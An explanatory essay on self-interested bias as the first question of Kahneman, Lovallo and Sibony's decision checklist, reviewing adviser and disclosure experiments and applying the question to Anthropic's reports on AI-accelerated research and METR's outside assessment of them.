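# Self-interested bias: the first question of Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony's decision checklist

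## What the first question asks and how a reviewer uses it

Self-interested bias is an error of judgement in favour of whatever benefits the person judging, whether or not they notice it. A sales manager who overrates a plan that would raise his own bonus may be showing this bias, even if he is sincere. *Before You Make That Big Decision* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2011) lists twelve questions for executives, and the first is about self-interested bias. Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist who had won the Nobel Prize in economics for his work on cognitive biases, Dan Lovallo was a professor of business strategy, and Olivier Sibony was a director at the consulting firm McKinsey.

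Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony's article in *Harvard Business Review* deals with a common situation in which one person, the reviewer, must accept a proposal, reject it, or pass it up the line. The people who wrote the proposal are the recommending team. People outside companies face much the same situation when they must decide whether to believe someone who gains from being believed, such as a drug maker describing its own trial or an AI company describing the safety of its own model.

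The checklist rests on the claim that people notice other people's biases more easily than their own. Intuitive thinking, which psychologists call System One, builds a single coherent story from the information at hand and gives no signal when that story is wrong. People therefore usually don't notice when their intuition fails, as they would if they failed at a hard sum. For this reason, Kahneman and colleagues think that learning about biases does little to rid people of their own. A reviewer can catch the error more easily by applying slow, deliberate reasoning (System Two) to someone else's intuition. In an exchange reported in McKinsey's *Biases in decision-making*, Kahneman called himself "much more optimistic about organizations than individuals" because organisations can set up systems to help.

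He may have been too pessimistic about individuals. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias, and one of the training methods it describes, an interactive game with feedback, reduced several biases for up to three months. The checklist depends only on the weaker claim that outsiders have a better view.

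The twelve questions are grouped by where the reviewer looks for the answer. The reviewer answers the first three alone, considering whether the team has a self-interested reason to err, whether it has fallen in love with its proposal, and whether anyone on it disagreed. The reviewer then puts questions 4 to 9 to the team. These cover misleading analogies, missing alternatives, missing information, the origin of the numbers, halo effects (assuming that someone who succeeded at one thing will succeed at another) and attachment to past decisions. The last three are about whether the proposal's base case is too optimistic, whether its worst case is bad enough, and whether the team has been too cautious.

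### Putting the question

Question 1 is whether there is reason to suspect "errors driven by the self-interest of the recommending team". The reviewer should never put this question to the team, because nobody can ask it without seeming to doubt the team's diligence or even its integrity, and Kahneman and colleagues think that such a conversation can only go badly. The reviewer loses little by not asking. A commission scheme and an organisation chart will often show who gains, and if people can't see their own biases, a team's assurance that it was impartial would be weak evidence anyway.

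The reviewer doesn't need to suspect anyone of lying. Kahneman and colleagues hold that rationalisation and self-deception (coming to believe what suits one's interests) are more common than lying. They point to research on physicians who sincerely thought their decisions were not for sale but still favoured their own interests. They give no figures for how common each is, and their claim is disputed. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies cost overruns in large projects, argues in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) that strategic misrepresentation is likely to dominate when stakes and political pressures are high, as in a decision to spend billions on a new Manhattan subway line. He had made a similar objection to an earlier article by Kahneman and Lovallo. He thought its account of over-optimistic planning was valid mainly where political pressure was insignificant.

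The team's stake and the likely direction of its error are the same whether it is deceiving itself or being dishonest. The distinction matters to the reviewer only because it affects how much the team can help correct the error. A self-deceived team may produce better figures once someone makes it look at the problem differently, while a dishonest one will produce whatever figures it needs.

Every team that makes a recommendation prefers one outcome and has some stake in it, meaning something to gain or lose. If any stake were enough, the answer to the first question would always be yes and the question would be useless. Kahneman and colleagues therefore tell the reviewer to judge whether the risk of error is significant, and to take special care with people who stand to gain more than usual. The gain may be money, but they think it is more often power in the organisation, reputation or career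 options. They don't define "usual", so the reviewer has to judge it from experience of other proposals.

A proposal may list several options of which only the team's preferred one is realistic, with the rest included to make it look good. This is a warning sign, and a reviewer who notices it should press harder on the remaining questions. Question 5 addresses the missing options by having the reviewer insist on at least one or two genuine alternatives and ask at what stage the team discarded the others.

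If the answer to question 1 is yes, the reviewer should check the proposal with extra care, especially for overoptimism. That leads to question 10, where the reviewer compares the team's forecast with an "outside view", the record of similar projects. Kahneman and colleagues warn that asking the team to revise its own estimates won't be enough, so the reviewer has to take the lead in bringing in the outside view. This also makes the remedy fairly robust to Flyvbjerg's objection.

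### The pricing case

The article follows three real executives under false names. One of them, Bob, is vice president of sales at a business services company. His senior regional vice president and several colleagues want the company to overhaul its pricing because they think it has lost bids and some of its best salespeople over its prices. Bob should recognise that lower prices will change what his sales staff earn, especially if their bonuses depend on revenue rather than margin.

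The article gives no figures for this, so these are invented. A service costs $80 to provide and sells for $100, and the sales team earns a 5% commission on revenue. The team proposes cutting the price to $90 and forecasts that sales will rise from 1,000 to 1,300.

| Invented figures | At $100 | At $90 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Revenue | $100,000 | $117,000 |
| Commission, 5% of revenue | $5,000 | $5,850 |
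| Margin before commission | $20,000 | $13,000 |

The team earns $850 more while the company's margin falls by $7,000. At the lower price, the commission exceeds its old level once sales pass 1,111, but the company needs 2,000 sales to recover its old margin. Any result between those two numbers therefore raises the team's commission while reducing the company's margin. A commission of 25% on margin would remove the conflict, because it would start at the same $5,000 and fall to $3,250.

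The price cut could still be the right decision. The table's figures depend on the company continuing to sell 1,000 units at $100, and the team argues that it can't. If sales at that price would fall below 650, the cut would be better for the company as well as for the team. At 600 units, for example, the margin without the cut would be $12,000. Question 1 doesn't settle whether Bob should cut prices, but it gives him a reason to check the sales forecasts with and without the cut, because a team paid on revenue has the most to gain from errors there that favor the cut.

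The real team had overlooked a different risk, that competitors might respond with a price war. Bob rejected the price cut and challenged the team to come up with an alternative. The team produced a marketing plan, which eventually succeeded.

### The ad hominem objection

Bob uses a yes to question 1 only to decide how closely to examine the price cut his salespeople recommend. He then judges the price cut on what he finds, so he isn't committing the ad hominem fallacy, which is answering an argument by attacking whoever made it. He would be if he rejected the price cut because his salespeople stood to gain from it. If a recommendation were a mathematical proof, he could check each step and ignore who wrote it. But a real recommendation contains estimates that he can't reproduce, and it may omit things that he doesn't know are missing. To some extent he has to take the team's word, so he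 has reason to look harder when self-interest might have biased it.

The acquisition case is the better illustration because the reviewer approved the proposal. Devesh is chief executive of a diversified industrial company, and his business development team wanted to buy a firm whose products would complement one of its core lines. He had grounds for suspicion because, if the team expected to run the acquired firm, its members had a motive for what Kahneman and colleagues call empire building. The team had also predicted the target's sales by extending a straight line, and Devesh realised he had seen no legal review of the target's patents. Further checks revealed problems that lowered the price significantly, and he signed the deal.

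A reviewer who examines one team's proposals more carefully than another's will find more faults in them, even if the two sets are equally good. Kahneman and colleagues partly guard against this by urging reviewers to routinely go through the whole checklist for decisions that are both important and recurring, rather than pick out the questions that appeal to them.

### When self-interest makes people cautious

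Bob's and Devesh's teams both had reasons to oversell. A personal stake can also keep someone from proposing a good investment. *Distortions and deceptions in strategic decisions* (Lovallo and Sibony, McKinsey Quarterly, 2006) describes a mid-level executive at a manufacturing company who found an investment with a 50–50 chance of losing $2 million or returning $10 million. If the $10 million is counted as a gain, the bet was worth $4 million on average. He never proposed it, because a failure would hurt his reputation and career prospects, and he didn't expect anyone to punish him for an investment the company never made.

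Ordinary dislike of losses doesn't explain this. According to the same article, most people will risk $1,000 on a 50-50 bet only if they could gain $2,000 to $2,500, and here the possible gain was five times the possible loss. Lovallo and Sibony think the executive's superiors would have found the bet attractive. His position differed from theirs because he had only one career, while the company could spread its risk over many projects.

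Question 1 is poorly suited to a case like this because a reviewer can only examine the proposals that arrive. Even if a watered-down version of the idea did arrive, the standard advice to look out for overoptimism would mislead the reviewer. Question 12, on excessive caution, fits better, and its remedy is for the reviewer to share responsibility for the risk. The 2006 McKinsey Quarterly article also mentions companies that require managers to submit their next-best ideas along with their recommendations, which gives a risky idea that a manager would have held back some chance of reaching the reviewer.

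### Who is fit to ask it

If people can't see their own biases, neither can reviewers, so Kahneman and colleagues say that whoever uses the checklist should be completely independent of the recommending team. Executives break this rule more easily than they realise. An executive who picks team members for their known opinions, or reveals a preference during the work, has in effect joined the team and can no longer judge its work. A common sign of this is that people start carrying out the decision before anyone has formally made it.

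Sibony's later work suggests that most reviewers don't meet that standard. *Are you ready to decide?*, which he wrote with Meissner and Wulf for McKinsey Quarterly, presents a shorter checklist and describes decision makers who took an active part in preparing the proposal as the more frequent case. These people need someone else to answer the questions, perhaps a colleague from another part of the company or an outside adviser. The chief financial officer could also do it, since Huyett and Koller, in *How CFOs can keep strategic decisions on track*, describe finance chiefs as often the most disinterested parties to a strategic decision. But Kahneman and colleagues observe that an insider whose main job is to criticise others quickly loses political capital, and they recommend rotating the role. A permanent critic would soon have a personal interest in not making too many enemies.

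### From "deceptions" to "interest biases"

The idea behind question 1 changed considerably over fifteen years. In 2006 Lovallo and Sibony separated distortions, which are errors in how people process information, from deceptions, which arise when an employee's incentives diverge from the company's interests. Such an employee has a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias a judgment they have a duty to make impartially. Their main example is a composite of several real mergers. The loudest advocate of the deal ran the company's largest division and would become the chief executive's undisputed successor if it went through. The chief financial officer voiced doubts. The other executives also had doubts, but they assumed that the boss favoured the deal and kept quiet to protect their careers. The merger went ahead and destroyed a lot of value. "Deception" is a harsh word for some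 of this, and Lovallo and Sibony describe the deceptions as only "more or less" conscious.

In *The case for behavioral strategy*, Lovallo and Sibony (2010) wrote of "interest biases" and added that people often sincerely believe their self-serving views. They widened the category to include emotional attachment to a brand or product, and honest disagreement about which of the company's goals matters most. Executives usually respond to such biases by discounting an enthusiastic subordinate's forecast or asking a neutral third party for an opinion, but Lovallo and Sibony considered these corrections too inexact and limited to help much. For instance, a flat discount on sales forecasts would make an honest estimate too low and might still leave a badly inflated one too high.

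In 2010, Lovallo and Sibony advised making interest biases explicit. Under the 2011 checklist, the reviewer must never ask the recommending team about them. I don't think the two conflict, because they apply at different times.

 

The 2010 advice to discuss interests openly applies when managers design the decision process, before anyone has a proposal to defend. They set the criteria in advance so that nobody can change them later to suit a favourite option, and they bring people with conflicting interests into the meeting. The 2011 advice to keep the question private applies when a reviewer assesses a proposal from particular people, because raising the same concern then would sound like an accusation. A company can state openly that it pays its sales staff on revenue while Bob keeps his suspicions about this price cut to himself.

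The appendix to *Noise* (2021), a book by Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, includes a version of the question in a checklist for a "decision observer", someone who watches a group deliberate and looks for signs of bias. The observer checks whether any of the decision makers "stand to gain more from one conclusion than another". The 2011 question applied only to the people making the recommendation, so it would not have covered a chief executive like Devesh, who might want a bigger company for much the same reasons as his deal team. The newer wording also omits the condition that the gain be larger than usual, which makes a yes easier to reach and less informative. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein offer their list as a starting point and expect observers to design their own.

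### Evidence for the checklist

Kahneman and colleagues open by saying that companies that worked at reducing bias in their decisions achieved returns up to seven percentage points higher. The figure comes from a survey that Lovallo and Sibony reported in 2010. Managers described 1,048 major decisions from the previous five years and rated how far they had applied 17 practices. Eight practices concerned the analysis, such as building a detailed financial model, and nine concerned the process, such as discussing views that contradicted the senior leader's. Among the 673 decisions with return figures, moving from the bottom quarter to the top quarter on process was associated with a return 6.9 points higher, compared with 5.3 points for the same move on analysis.

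This is a correlation, and the managers reported both the quality of the process and the outcome. People who know that a decision turned out well tend to remember the process behind it as a good one. Lovallo and Sibony tried to limit this bias by asking about a typical decision and leaving the questions about performance until the end, but their respondents still knew the outcomes. The survey also can't rule out that capable managers both run better meetings and choose better investments. Most importantly, it didn't test the checklist, which came out a year later, or its first question.

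Question 1 applies to the article as well. The biographical notes disclose that Sibony was a director at McKinsey and Lovallo a senior adviser to it, and a firm that advises companies on strategy gains if executives believe that better decision processes raise returns. This is a reason to check the article's most optimistic number, though not to dismiss the article. That number reflects a correlation, which the word "achieved" makes sound like an effect. The article's other main support is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which it credits with a spectacular fall in complications and deaths. Surgery is very different from corporate strategy, and question 4 is meant to catch arguments that rely on a single memorable success.

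Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of the 2011 checklist. Meissner, Sibony and Wulf tried a shorter checklist of their own with 26 senior executives, who judged that 73% of the proposals they examined weren't ready for a decision. The study had no comparison group and doesn't show whether the eventual decisions improved, and the shorter checklist covers confirmation bias and overconfidence but not self-interest. *ABI Approach* (2024), a proposal for identifying bias automatically, borrows question 9 of the 2011 checklist, on sunk costs. The wider literature doesn't fill the gap. Of the 100 experiments that Fasolo and colleagues reviewed, only two dealt with decisions by groups, and only five of the 32 that tried to change how people think took place in the field. There is much better evidence that having a stake in the outcome biases judgement, mostly from experiments on advisers.

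## Studies of advisers who have a stake in their advice

Kahneman and colleagues claim that a stake shifts sincere professionals' advice towards their own interests by changing what they believe. Researchers can test whether a stake changes advice by paying some advisers to favour an option and comparing their advice with other people's. Testing whether it changes beliefs is harder because an adviser who lies to a client may also lie to a researcher who asks whether the advice was sincere. The most useful experiments therefore change something that would affect advisers who deceive themselves but not those who lie, or pay advisers for accurate judgments given in private.

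### Learning about the commission first

Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020), in *Bribing the Self*, asked people to recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them $1 if they recommended investment A. Every adviser learned of the commission before giving advice, some before they saw the investments and others only afterwards. The researchers also varied how good an excuse the investments gave an adviser for preferring A.

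| Share of advisers recommending A | Told of the commission before seeing the investments | Told after |
|---|---|---|
| Good excuse for preferring A | over 60% | 33% |
| Weaker excuse | 53% | 25% |
| No excuse | about 30% | about 30% |

Someone who wants the dollar will recommend A no matter when they learn of the commission, and someone who ignores the commission will give the same advice either way. The order should matter only to people who haven't yet formed an opinion when they learn which investment pays, because they can then look at the investments with a reason to like A. Advisers who have already decided that B is better would have to go against their own judgement to earn the dollar, and many of them won't. The effect of timing also disappeared when the investments gave advisers no excuse to recommend A, as it should if advisers need some grounds for persuading themselves.

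Advisers also chose A when they picked an investment for themselves. An adviser who had recommended A but privately preferred B would have had no financial reason to choose A, although some advisers may have wanted their choice to match the advice they had just given.

The bottom row of the table gives less support to the theory that most bias is sincere. About three in ten advisers recommended A even without an excuse, and presumably most of them did so knowingly. When there was an excuse, hearing about the commission early added nearly another three in ten. Deliberate selling and self-deception therefore look about equally common in this experiment. Kahneman and colleagues thought self-deception was more common, and these figures don't settle their disagreement with Flyvbjerg.

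Two of the same researchers, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, later ran a much larger set of experiments, with 9,323 advisers, reported in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023). They described each product as an urn of five balls, from which the client would draw one. Product A held three $2 balls and two worth nothing, so it paid $1.20 on average. Product B was equally likely to be good, with four $2 balls, or bad, with two. The adviser saw one ball drawn from B and earned 15 cents for recommending whichever product carried the commission.

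A $2 ball raises the chance that B is good from 1/2 to 2/3, which makes B worth about $1.33. A worthless ball lowers the chance to 1/4, which makes B worth $1.00. An adviser whose commission was for recommending the worse option could therefore earn 15 cents by costing the client 13 or 20 cents on average. These advisers gave better advice if they saw the ball before they learned about their commission. The order made no difference when the commission was for the better option.

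Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then let advisers choose whether to see the ball or their commission first. When the choice was free, 55% of a group who said they worked in finance or law asked to see the ball first, as did 45% of a general online sample. When the choice cost money, 30% of advisers paid to see the ball first and 41% paid to see their commission first. Only 13% asked for the commission first when the researchers reduced what advisers could gain from distorting their beliefs, which suggests that curiosity alone doesn't explain why 41% paid to see it first. Some people seem to set up their own self-deception, so the line between self-deception and lying is less clear than the checklist implies.

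Among advisers who wanted to see their commission before looking at the ball, those who did so were more likely to recommend the product that paid them than those who had to look at the ball first. An organisation that wants advisers to see the evidence before their incentive should therefore require it, since the advisers who most need this protection are unlikely to choose it. It could ask an outside expert for an assessment before revealing which side is paying. It can't do this with Bob's sales staff, who already know how their commission works.

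### Taking a side

Advisers may be biased even without a commission. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sporting goods chain sold lifetime memberships for $70 and counted all the money as that year's income. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

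This was a weak manipulation, since the cases were hypothetical and no auditor earned anything by pleasing a client. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Still, the difference of eight percentage points only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. When the auditors worked out the right figures for themselves, the gap between the groups didn't pass it.

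The second experiment gives stronger evidence about belief. Moore and colleagues put 112 people into groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and each of them had an agent. The agents first gave their clients a public valuation of the company, then gave the experimenter a private one. For the private valuation, they were told to be as impartial as they could and were offered a $3 bonus if they came within $3 million of the valuation by a panel of neutral experts.

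The experts, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both averages were outside the range that earned the bonus. The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuations by $0.89 million, but their average was $3.6 million above the experts' figure. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below.

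Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some depended on the client to reward them afterwards. The form of the fee made no significant difference to their private valuations. Agents on the flat fee favoured their clients even though they gained nothing by it, so affiliation alone was enough to bias them. The result is weaker evidence that money adds no further bias, because the 56 agents were divided among two roles and three kinds of fee. With only about nine agents in each combination, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

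In a third experiment every agent received the flat fee, and Moore and colleagues varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, while others spent a few minutes chatting with them about home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and closeness to the client had no significant effect. Agents could also bet on their accuracy. Of all the agents, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were.

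Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' private valuations may instead reflect a wish to be consistent with what they had just told their clients. A $3 bonus may not be enough to make someone admit that their public advice was wrong. But people who recommend things at work have also usually argued for them in public, and have more to lose by backing down.

These experiments suggest that question 1 is too narrow if reviewers use it only to look for bonuses. Paying Bob's team on margin would remove its financial reason to favour a price cut, but the team would still have spent weeks arguing for one. The checklist's second question, which asks whether the team has fallen in love with its proposal, partly covers this.

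Professionals also judge conflict-of-interest rules differently when the rules would apply to them. In a survey published in 2012, 179 physicians, 224 financial advisers and 1,430 members of the public rated the fairness and effectiveness of a conflict-of-interest policy for either medicine or finance. Physicians were more critical of the medical version and financial advisers of the financial one, while the public rated the two about the same. The professionals may have known of practical problems in their own field that outsiders missed, but the results are still a reason not to let a profession write its own rules unaided.

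### Small stakes and a field study

Most of these experiments recruited members of the public online or through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, for stakes of 15 cents to a few dollars. The experiments show that a small stake, or merely a role, can bias advice, but not how large the bias is in a company where someone's career depends on the answer. Larger stakes increase the temptation, but professionals also have training, reputations and the fear of lawsuits to restrain them. Moore and colleagues say that perhaps the most serious limitation of their work is that none of their participants risked punishment for fraud. They doubt that such deterrents cancel the bias, because the rewards for pleasing a client are immediate and punishment is distant and uncertain.

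Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied a case with much more money at stake. They tested the common belief that, before the 2008 financial crisis, bankers knew the housing market would crash and kept selling mortgage securities because it was profitable. They used public records to trace the personal property dealings of 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business, mostly drawn from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in real estate.

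Managers who expected a crash should have sold property between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more. On average they instead bought second homes and moved into more expensive ones, and their housing investments did significantly worse than those of both comparison groups. The difference was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York. Large bonuses might explain some of the buying, but the analysts worked for similar firms and probably had good years too. Between 2007 and 2009 the managers also sold many of the homes they had bought during the boom, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

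This is hard to reconcile with a general conspiracy of people who saw the crash coming, but it doesn't show that the managers' stake caused their optimism. Cheng and colleagues say their tests can't separate the possible reasons for the managers' unawareness, and that even someone who weighed all available information rationally might have missed the bubble. In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. If so, informed outsiders had a better view of the market, although these lawyers also earn money from a housing boom.

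A manager could also have been sincere about house prices and dishonest about the securities. The managers weren't subprime borrowers, so their homes are weak evidence of what they thought about the risky loans inside the products they sold. In emails since uncovered by lawsuits, people who issued such products called them garbage. Sincere optimism and deceit probably existed in the same firms, and sometimes in the same person.

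### How people respond to a disclosed conflict

Many professions handle conflicts of interest by disclosing them, on the theory that the listener will then discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in 2005 by having people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure seems to make some advisers feel free to exaggerate, perhaps because the listener can no longer complain of being misled.

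The three researchers published a follow-up in 2011. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of that follow-up, by Sunita Sah in 2019, as successful. Sah's advisers recommended sale prices for houses to people who knew less about the houses, and their advice was again more biased when they disclosed their conflict of interest. Like the original researchers, she found little or no sign that disclosure made the listeners discount the advice more. When she combined her data with theirs, the listeners were financially worse off with disclosure than without it.

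In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah found that disclosure could reduce bias as well as increase it, depending on whether the setting reminded advisers to put clients first or to look after themselves. Ordinary participants playing financial advisers tended to become more biased. The coin-jar result may therefore not apply to professionals with a strong code of conduct. In the experiment in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, concern for reputation kept advisers honest only when they didn't have to disclose their conflict of interest. Advisers who had to disclose it skewed their estimates in their own favour.

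Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated and extended the coin-jar study and found that disclosing a conflict could also hurt people by putting them off sound advice. Most of the conflicted advice in his experiments wasn't biased. Disclosure was more likely to help when the adviser knew only a little more than the listener, and more likely to do harm when the adviser knew much more. That is awkward for a reviewer, who depends most on the recommending team when it knows far more than anyone else.

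People whose job is to evaluate evidence don't necessarily do better. Maderer (2019), in a Carnegie Mellon University news report, describes a study in which telling journal reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest didn't change the reviewers' recommendations or their ratings of the papers' methods, conclusions or objectivity. The reviewers may have decided that they could judge the work directly, which is reasonable unless the authors' interests influenced which results they left out.

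*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised field experiment in which patients received letters about their doctors' financial ties to industry. The letters taught patients about the ties, but the researchers concluded that disclosure is not a complete solution if the aim is for patients to allow for bias in their decisions. Disclosure made face to face can also make advice harder to refuse. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (*The Burden of Disclosure*) found that people could trust advice less after a disclosure yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser get what the adviser wanted.

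Some laboratory studies have found that disclosure works well. Cain and Banker (2020) argue that it works best in experiments where the adviser is unrealistically obvious about lying on purpose. People know to discount advice from a liar, but they find it harder to discount advice from a doctor who is plainly sincere, which is the more common problem in medicine.

In Robertson's experiments, access to a second adviser who had no conflict of interest helped people most. Disclosure also worked better when such an adviser was available, since people could consult that adviser instead of guessing how much to discount the first one's advice. But people were poor judges of when they needed unbiased advice, so Robertson suggests requiring or subsidising second opinions.

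### Overestimating self-interest

People who discount a particular adviser's advice too little may still be too cynical about people in general. In 1998 Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood. According to Experimental History's *Startling differences between humans*, 63% said they would do it for free and 73% said they would for $15. The students thought that far fewer of their peers would give blood for free, and they expected payment to matter much more than it did.

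Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated this with 800 Americans and 799 people in Britain. Both groups overestimated the effect of payment on willingness to give blood by a little under 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. They also overestimated how much being a smoker would affect someone's views on smoking policy, by 0.75 standard deviations in the American sample and 0.84 in the British one. However, participants only reported their intentions and opinions, and nobody had to give blood. People may have overstated their own generosity, in which case the true overestimate of payment's effect would be smaller.

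Miller and Ratner's result is compatible with the research on disclosure because the two concern different judgements. Their participants predicted what strangers would do for money, with no other information to use. Someone receiving advice has a specific recommendation from a person who seems to know more, and people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. A reviewer could make both mistakes about the same proposal, by assuming that the sales team cares only about its commission and still starting from the team's forecast.

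Moore and colleagues found that agents favoured their clients even when paid a flat fee. This suggests that a reviewer who thinks of self-interest mainly as pay may be too suspicious of a well-paid team and not suspicious enough of an unpaid advocate.

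## AI companies' claims compared with outside assessments

Bob could send his sales team away to find another plan, and Devesh could delay his acquisition until he saw more evidence. A member of the public who reads an AI company's report on its own models can do neither, and often a regulator can't either. The company holds the data, decides how much to publish, and usually doesn't need the reader's agreement to proceed.

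Kahneman and colleagues tell reviewers never to ask a team about its self-interest, because the conversation would go badly. An outsider such as a member of parliament has an advantage here, because they have no working relationship with an AI company to protect and can ask openly. Most outsiders are also independent of the company, as the checklist requires, unless they own its shares or work for a rival.

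### Checking a single claim

A reviewer who can't send questions back has to do more of the work alone. It helps to take one claim at a time:

1. State the claim exactly, including what it measures, which models it covers and over what period.
2. List what the company gains or loses if people believe it.
3. Say which way each of these stakes would push the claim.
4. Judge whether the stakes are larger than usual. Every AI company gains from looking both capable and safe, so it is more useful to compare the claim with others by the same company. One that decides whether a safety rule applies deserves more suspicion than one about a new feature.
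5. Find a check that would expose an error in the direction of the stake. If a company has reason to understate what its model can do, a test the model fails is poor reassurance, because a badly designed test would give the same result.

### How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes regular reports on the risks they pose. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) considered how much AI was speeding up AI development, which could outpace safety work and regulation. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

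A twofold speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI doing research rather than something else, such as more computing power. Anthropic wrote this threshold, changed it between consecutive risk reports, and decides when the threshold has been met.

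Anthropic also wrote a private version of the August report, which it showed to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

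Nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical significance. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but disagreed about the threshold, which it thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed.

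Anthropic had several stakes in this figure, and they don't all pull the same way.

| Anthropic's stake | Pull on the reported speed-up |
|---|---|
| Avoiding the duties and scrutiny that come with crossing its threshold | Down |
| Convincing investors that AI-driven research works | Up |
| Winning support for its chief executive's call to slow the industry down | Up |
| Keeping its methods from competitors | Towards less detail, whatever the figure |

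Anthropic's incentive to impress investors was stronger than usual because it was about to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October filing for that sale as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The incentive to avoid duties was also unusually strong because the estimate was so close to the threshold that a small change in wording could put it on either side.

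### METR's estimate

Checking a company's claims for understatement requires data on its unreleased models, since its public ones lag behind. METR got such data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal benchmark scores, computing use and headcount.

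METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Brinsa adds that the METR team wasn't unanimous, and that a slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look bigger than it was.

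METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, so the exact wording of the August claim matters. Suppose progress is running at 2.0 times the old rate and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI's contribution the rate would be 1.2, so AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. On these figures, Anthropic could still have said in October that AI hadn't doubled the speed of its research. But the same figures would meet its threshold, which is that overall progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the reason.

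In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone can set up experiments 12 times faster and still have to wait for the computers to run them, so the results are compatible with a doubling of overall progress.

The October estimate is only weak evidence that the August report was wrong, because the estimate covers later months and a slightly different quantity. The private version of the report is better evidence, because the same company wrote it at the same time about the same quantity and was less sure in that version that the speed-up was below two.

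### The securities filing

In the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

A reviewer who considered only Anthropic's safety duties would have expected it to report too little acceleration, while one who considered only the share sale would have expected it to report too much. A reviewer who listed both interests could have explained an error in either direction afterwards, but could not have used the list to predict the direction beforehand.

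The prediction might still hold if Anthropic tailored its claims to its audience. It gave the lower figure in a document for people worried about safety and announced that it had met the threshold in a document for investors. But there are also more ordinary explanations. Anthropic had newer models by November, METR had just published its estimate, and a company that sells shares can be sued for leaving out something important. Anthropic also claimed less in the filing than it might have. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version, thought the company had already crossed the threshold on observed progress. By relying on expected progress, Anthropic avoided saying that it had missed the crossing in August. A cautious company might have written the same thing, since METR's own range began at 1.3.

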